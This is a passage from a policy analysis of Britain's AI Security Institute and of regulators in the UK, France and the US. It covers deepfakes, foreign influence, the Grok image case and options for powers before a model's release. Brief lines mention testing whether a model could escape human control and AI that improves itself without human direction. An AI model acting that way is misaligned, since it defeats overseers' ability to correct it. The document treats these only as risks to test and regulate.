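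Other government decisions make this reading harder to accept. In 2025 the government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed a State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. The Action Plan also recommends that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". To apply that rule, officials have to judge the political leanings of American products.

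CAISI could bring its test closer to a free speech principle with little extra work. It could record whether an answer matches a government's official line, without judging whether that line is true, and do the same for several governments, including the American one. The score for Kimi K2 Thinking already comes close, but it covers only one party's line.

### Who can act on election fakes and foreign influence

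Britain, France and the United States all divide these powers among several authorities. None of them has given any to its AI safety institute.

| Authority | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| UK Electoral Commission | Fine campaigners who do not put their names on online campaign material | It does not rule on whether campaign claims are true |
| UK police and courts | Prosecute foreign interference; punish or ban false statements of fact about a candidate's character or conduct | False claims about policy are mostly lawful |
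| Ofcom | Make platforms reduce illegal foreign interference | It has no general power over lawful falsehoods |
| French judges | Order a platform to stop the spread of false claims before a national election | Opinion, parody and exaggeration |
| Arcom, France's media regulator | Suspend a foreign-controlled broadcaster that deliberately spreads false information before a national election | Ordinary social media posts |
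| VIGINUM, France's foreign interference service | Detect and expose campaigns | It cannot order anyone to remove anything |
| US Federal Election Commission | Seek penalties against candidates who fraudulently pose as an opponent | Most fakes by private citizens |
| US Justice Department | Prosecute undeclared foreign agents and seize their web domains | Americans who repeat foreign propaganda of their own accord |

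#### Britain

British law deals better with false attacks on a candidate's character than with lies about policy. If a fake recording shows a candidate admitting to theft, the candidate can ask a court to ban its repetition, and anyone who published it to affect the election result may have committed an offence. A fake in which the candidate promises to cut pensions could cost more votes, but the courts have treated statements about political positions differently from those about personal character.

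In November 2023, a fake recording seemed to capture Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, dismissing Armistice Day commemorations. Khan said it nearly caused serious disorder, but the Metropolitan Police concluded that it was not a criminal offence. Two months later it became a crime to send a message one knows to be false in order to cause someone psychological or physical harm. The new offence might cover a repeat of the Khan recording if police could prove that intention, but it would not cover a fake whose maker wanted only to win votes.

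Foreign interference is a crime under the National Security Act 2023, and platforms have duties to deal with it under the Online Safety Act. These duties are difficult to carry out because a platform has to connect a post with a foreign state, and the post's author will have tried to hide that connection. Any restriction must also respect the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, so an authority has to show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

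#### France

Of the three countries, France gives its judges the most direct power. Under a 2018 law, a candidate, a party or a prosecutor, among others, can ask a judge for an order against a false claim during roughly the three months before a national election, and the judge must decide within 48 hours. The claim must be inaccurate or misleading, likely to distort the vote, and spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. For the presidential election due in April 2027, the period begins on 1 January.

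France's Constitutional Council upheld the law but narrowed it so that a judge may act only if the falsehood and the risk to the vote are both obvious. In the first case, in 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused because the post exaggerated an event that had happened. The law would be even harder to apply to a chatbot that gave each user a different private argument, because there might be no single false claim to identify.

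VIGINUM avoids part of the free speech problem by looking at how content spreads as well as what it contains. Hundreds of false accounts that post the same video within a minute are suspicious whatever the video is about. Since 2024 it has also been a crime in France, including outside election periods, to publish a generated image or recording of someone without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled.

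#### The United States

Officials have the least power to restrict false speech in the United States, because of the First Amendment. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and refused to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Lies that cause a specific harm, such as fraud or defamation, remain punishable.

California passed a law against deceptive AI-generated election material in 2024. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

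The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on deepfakes. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies to any technology. The ban would cover a campaign that issued a fake statement in its opponent's name, but usually not a supporter who made the same fake on their own.

The Justice Department can do more about foreign campaigns, because it can act on who runs them and how they operate. In September 2024 it seized 32 web domains from a Russian operation called Doppelganger, which had imitated the sites of real news organisations. Prosecutors relied on laws against money laundering and trademark infringement, so they did not have to prove that any of the articles were false.

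## Who should be responsible

British ministers, MPs and campaigners have argued since 2025 about whether AISI should remain an adviser. They mostly have advanced AI in general in mind, but the outcome will also affect who can act on generated content. At least four arrangements are possible:

- Institutes advise, and regulators act where people use AI. This is British government policy.
- An institute or a new regulator gets binding powers over models before their release. Several groups of MPs and campaigners want some version of this.
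- Institutes leave generated content to others and spend their time on the gravest risks. This is a possibility suggested by some of the arguments in the British debate, not a proposal from one of those groups.
- Mandates stay as they are, but institutes have to share test results with regulators. This too is a possibility and not yet anybody's campaign.

### Advice first, regulation later

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not say yes or no. She described AISI's work as research into the most serious risks, and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", under data protection, equality and other laws.

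In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to redesign the institute to improve that access (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). AISI helps developers reduce risks before a launch, and regulators enforce the law afterwards. In April, Narayan added that AISI's findings had led to "tangible changes" in models before release.

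*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when a company wants to fix the problem, as any company would if its chatbot could help build a biological weapon. A company might be less eager to stop its model from generating nude images of strangers if its customers enjoy making them.

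If a company refuses, nobody in Britain can easily stop the launch. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI could advise against it but not prevent it. Regulators have little more power. At an earlier hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the equality regulator said it could not refuse approval for a new AI product. The ICO said companies must consult it about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had no veto. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system, his main example was the law on automated decisions. He said most other regulators check compliance after release.

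Regulators also differ greatly in their resources. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 have remits relating to AI. Ofcom told the committee it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The chair of the equality regulator said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years.

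The government replies that it closes gaps in the law when it finds them. Narayan gave the example of the power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. He prefers to start from a particular harm because that makes it easier to write a suitable rule, which is reasonable, since "AI risk" is too vague to regulate. But he also told the committee that he had not seen a single review of the gaps across AI as a whole. Without one, ministers are likely to learn about many gaps from people who have already been harmed.

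### Powers before release

On 3 February 2026, 48 MPs wrote to Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, about the sexualised images Grok had produced. Their letter, TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), calls Ofcom's intervention "swift, but reactive". The MPs wanted a law requiring AI products to be safe at launch. They also pointed out that the government's planned ban on undressing apps would cover only products made for that purpose, not general tools such as Grok.

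The letter complains only that nobody outside government knew whether AISI had assessed the risks, and does not ask for AISI to have the new powers. Anneliese Dodds, who led the letter, raised the question again in the Commons on 20 May. According to Westminster Brief, she said AISI's pre-release analysis "did not prevent" the images and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She assumed that AISI had tested Grok, which ministers have refused to confirm. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and conversations on further policy were continuing.

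Other proposals are more specific, but they would give the powers to different bodies:

- The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published in September, calls for a new independent body set up by statute. AI systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval, and the law would ban some uses outright.
- The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment.
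- ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI itself into the regulator.

An international version of the ControlAI plan would apply to models above certain thresholds of computing power and general ability. These thresholds suit ControlAI's main concern, superintelligent AI, but many image editors would probably fall below both. The human rights committee's proposal fits generated content better because it classifies systems by the harm they may do. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee names sexual deepfakes of women and girls among the harms it heard about. It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

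Ministers once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and to introduce binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. However, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, and an institute can be established in law without having the power to stop anything.

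Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which can do great good or great damage and which nobody would sell without a specialist regulator. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, said the choice of analogy was central to the question, because governments usually leave general-purpose technologies such as electricity to each sector's regulator.

The comparison with medicines works reasonably well for an image editor, whose likely misuse is easy to predict and test for. But approval would take a lot of work, because the regulator would need to approve major new features as well as models. A regulator that had approved only Grok's image model would have missed the editing button that xAI added later.

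The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, opposes giving these powers to AISI. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that acting as a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a "trusted, independent technical body". Engineers who now show AISI a fault and discuss how to fix it might communicate through lawyers instead.

One answer is to give the powers to a separate regulator and let AISI keep testing, as the human rights committee's plan would allow. The regulator would still need AISI's expertise, so the two could not be entirely separate. The Tony Blair Institute itself once proposed a national laboratory as the "brain" of a British and an international regulator, arguing in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* that the subject needed an unusually close combination of research and regulation. The European AI Office already does both jobs, but it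 has had its main powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies have become less open with it.

British powers would also be hard to use abroad. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the business committee describes them as outside the UK's jurisdiction. Breeze said large technology companies have offices, staff and customers in Britain, and so have good reason to obey, but that smaller and riskier services often do not. Compulsory testing might therefore work best on big companies, several of which already let AISI test their models.

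### Concentrating on the gravest risks

An institute with limited staff could decide that generated content already has enough regulators. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 AISI's leaders warned the prime minister that no known method ensures an AI model will always act as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Few other public bodies could study this problem, whereas Ofcom, the ICO and the police all have some responsibility for harmful images.

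The Tony Blair Institute comes close to this position. The tasks it proposes for AISI concern frontier AI, the most capable models, but it does not say that others should take responsibility for AI-generated content.

A lack of money alone is a weak reason to give up the subject. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of this is for testing, and experienced testers remain hard to find. But testing whether an image editor will undress people takes far less skill and time than testing whether a model could escape human control.

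A bigger problem is that content regulators do not usually see a model before its launch. If AISI stopped testing image models, Ofcom could examine them only after release, with the same access as the public. The United States has already tried something similar, and NIST's continuing work on deepfakes does not cover stopping a model from making sexual images.

AISI could reduce the loss by teaching Ofcom's specialists its methods before withdrawing. Ofcom staff also have a legal defence that AISI lacks for handling generators of child abuse images. This arrangement would work for products already on sale. For unreleased models, Ofcom would still need an invitation, and a company may not want to invite the body that could later fine it.

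British ministers have not settled which risks to put first. In February Narayan welcomed a shift in the international debate from distant risks to harms "here and now", such as those to children and women. By November the prime minister was talking mainly about AI that improves itself.

### A duty to share results

AISI already talks to Ofcom, according to Narayan, but he mentioned no duty for AISI to share its findings. Parliament could create one without changing what either body covers or setting up a new regulator. Ofcom would then learn before the public which products had failed tests, and AISI's work would more often lead to action.

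Companies would have reason to object, because a developer that invites AISI to look for faults would in effect be helping to prepare a case against itself. The worst companies could avoid this by never inviting AISI, so the duty might fall only on those that cooperate.

Parliament could limit the duty to serious faults that a company had not fixed by an agreed date. It could also let regulators use a result to decide what to ask, but not as evidence for a fine unless the company agreed. The EU has a similar restriction on information shared between its AI and platform laws. These limits would protect much of the existing trust, though a cautious company might still hold back.

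The ICO may need the duty less than other regulators do, because it is gaining powers to compel witnesses and to require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. With those powers, it could order its own test of a product and would not have to rely on AISI having done one.

### An image model about to be released

Suppose a company gives AISI an image editor a month before launch, and AISI finds that it undresses clothed adults in 40 of 100 attempts.

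Under the present policy, AISI reports the result and the company chooses whether to repair the editor. If the company launches it without a repair, Ofcom and the ICO can investigate what happens afterwards. A regulator with powers before release could hold the launch until the company had fixed the fault. It would first have to decide how many failures are acceptable, and the lack of any such definition is the first gap the business committee lists.

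If AISI had left generated content to others, perhaps nobody outside the company would have made the 100 attempts. With a duty to share, Ofcom would have had the result before launch and could have asked at once whether the company had assessed the risk. In the Grok case, this might have saved some of the two weeks before Ofcom opened its investigation, but probably not much of the nine months that followed.

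### An open-weight model already in circulation

Once thousands of people have copied a model, a power to stop its release is useless. The business committee recognises this and wants stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which could help with the next model. These safeguards would still be difficult to enforce against a developer in China, where companies are publishing more and more open-weight models.

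AISI can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission. It could share the results with Ofcom and the police without losing access, because no company has shown it anything in confidence. The results could help them choose which hosting sites to approach and recognise a model on a suspect's computer. The case for a duty to share is therefore strongest for downloaded models. If AISI gave up work on generated content, regulators would lose technical help that no company can withdraw, so these models are also a poor reason for it to stop.

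If action is left to the regulators, in practice they have to pursue the people who misuse the model and the sites that host it. This is slow, but the copies could not be recalled under any other arrangement either.

### A lawful but misleading political video

A party supporter generates a video of a filthy hospital ward that does not exist and posts it to attack the government's record. The video names nobody, and no foreign state is involved.

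Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom has no power over lawful disinformation, because Parliament decided to leave out material that is legal but harmful to adults. He was not aware of any other British body that regulates it. There is therefore no regulator to handle this case at the point of use. A duty to share would not help either, because Ofcom could not act on the result. If AISI stopped working on generated content, the video would spread just as it does now.

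A regulator with powers before release could require the video tool to add a watermark, but it could hardly require the tool to block scenes of hospital wards, which film-makers and health charities have good reasons to show. Some platforms might still act against the video because, according to Breeze, European law on disinformation has led some companies to take measures that reach beyond Europe. Otherwise, the hospital, journalists and political opponents would have to say that the ward is not real.

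### What the arrangements cost

No country has tried all of these arrangements, so the entries below are partly guesswork.

| Arrangement | Access to companies | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute advises, regulators act later | Good where companies volunteer | Institute needs companies' goodwill | Early tests, slow enforcement |
| Institute becomes the regulator | Guaranteed by law, but companies may volunteer less | Less need to please companies, more pressure from ministers and lawsuits | Launches wait for approval |
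| Separate regulator gets the powers | Institute may keep companies' trust | Testing stays apart from punishment | Launches wait, and two bodies must coordinate |
| Institute leaves content to others | Little change at the largest developers | Fewer political disputes | Faster on the gravest risks, slower on image tools |
| Institute must share results | Companies may hold back unreleased models | Institute may look like the regulator's scout | Regulators start sooner |

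Access is a serious concern only for models that a company has not released. A sensible first step would be to require sharing for products on sale and open-weight models, where AISI has little to lose.

A separate regulator with the power to order fixes to unreleased models looks better than making AISI the regulator, because engineers could still speak fairly freely to AISI. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 would help with access, but it would not obviously let anyone stop a launch.

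### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
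2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not mention generated content, deepfakes or labels. The fourth guardrail could cover fraudsters and makers of sexual deepfakes, since they are bad actors, but the risk Burnham described at length was AI that improves itself without human direction. Independent checks would partly meet the MPs' demands. The guardrail does not specify whether the experts could see a model before release, or what would happen if they found a fault.

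The compact could also delay a British law. When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner. Ten days before his announcement, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

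Unlike the Network, the G20 includes China, which gives it an advantage in dealing with open-weight models. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could still include tests of image and voice models.
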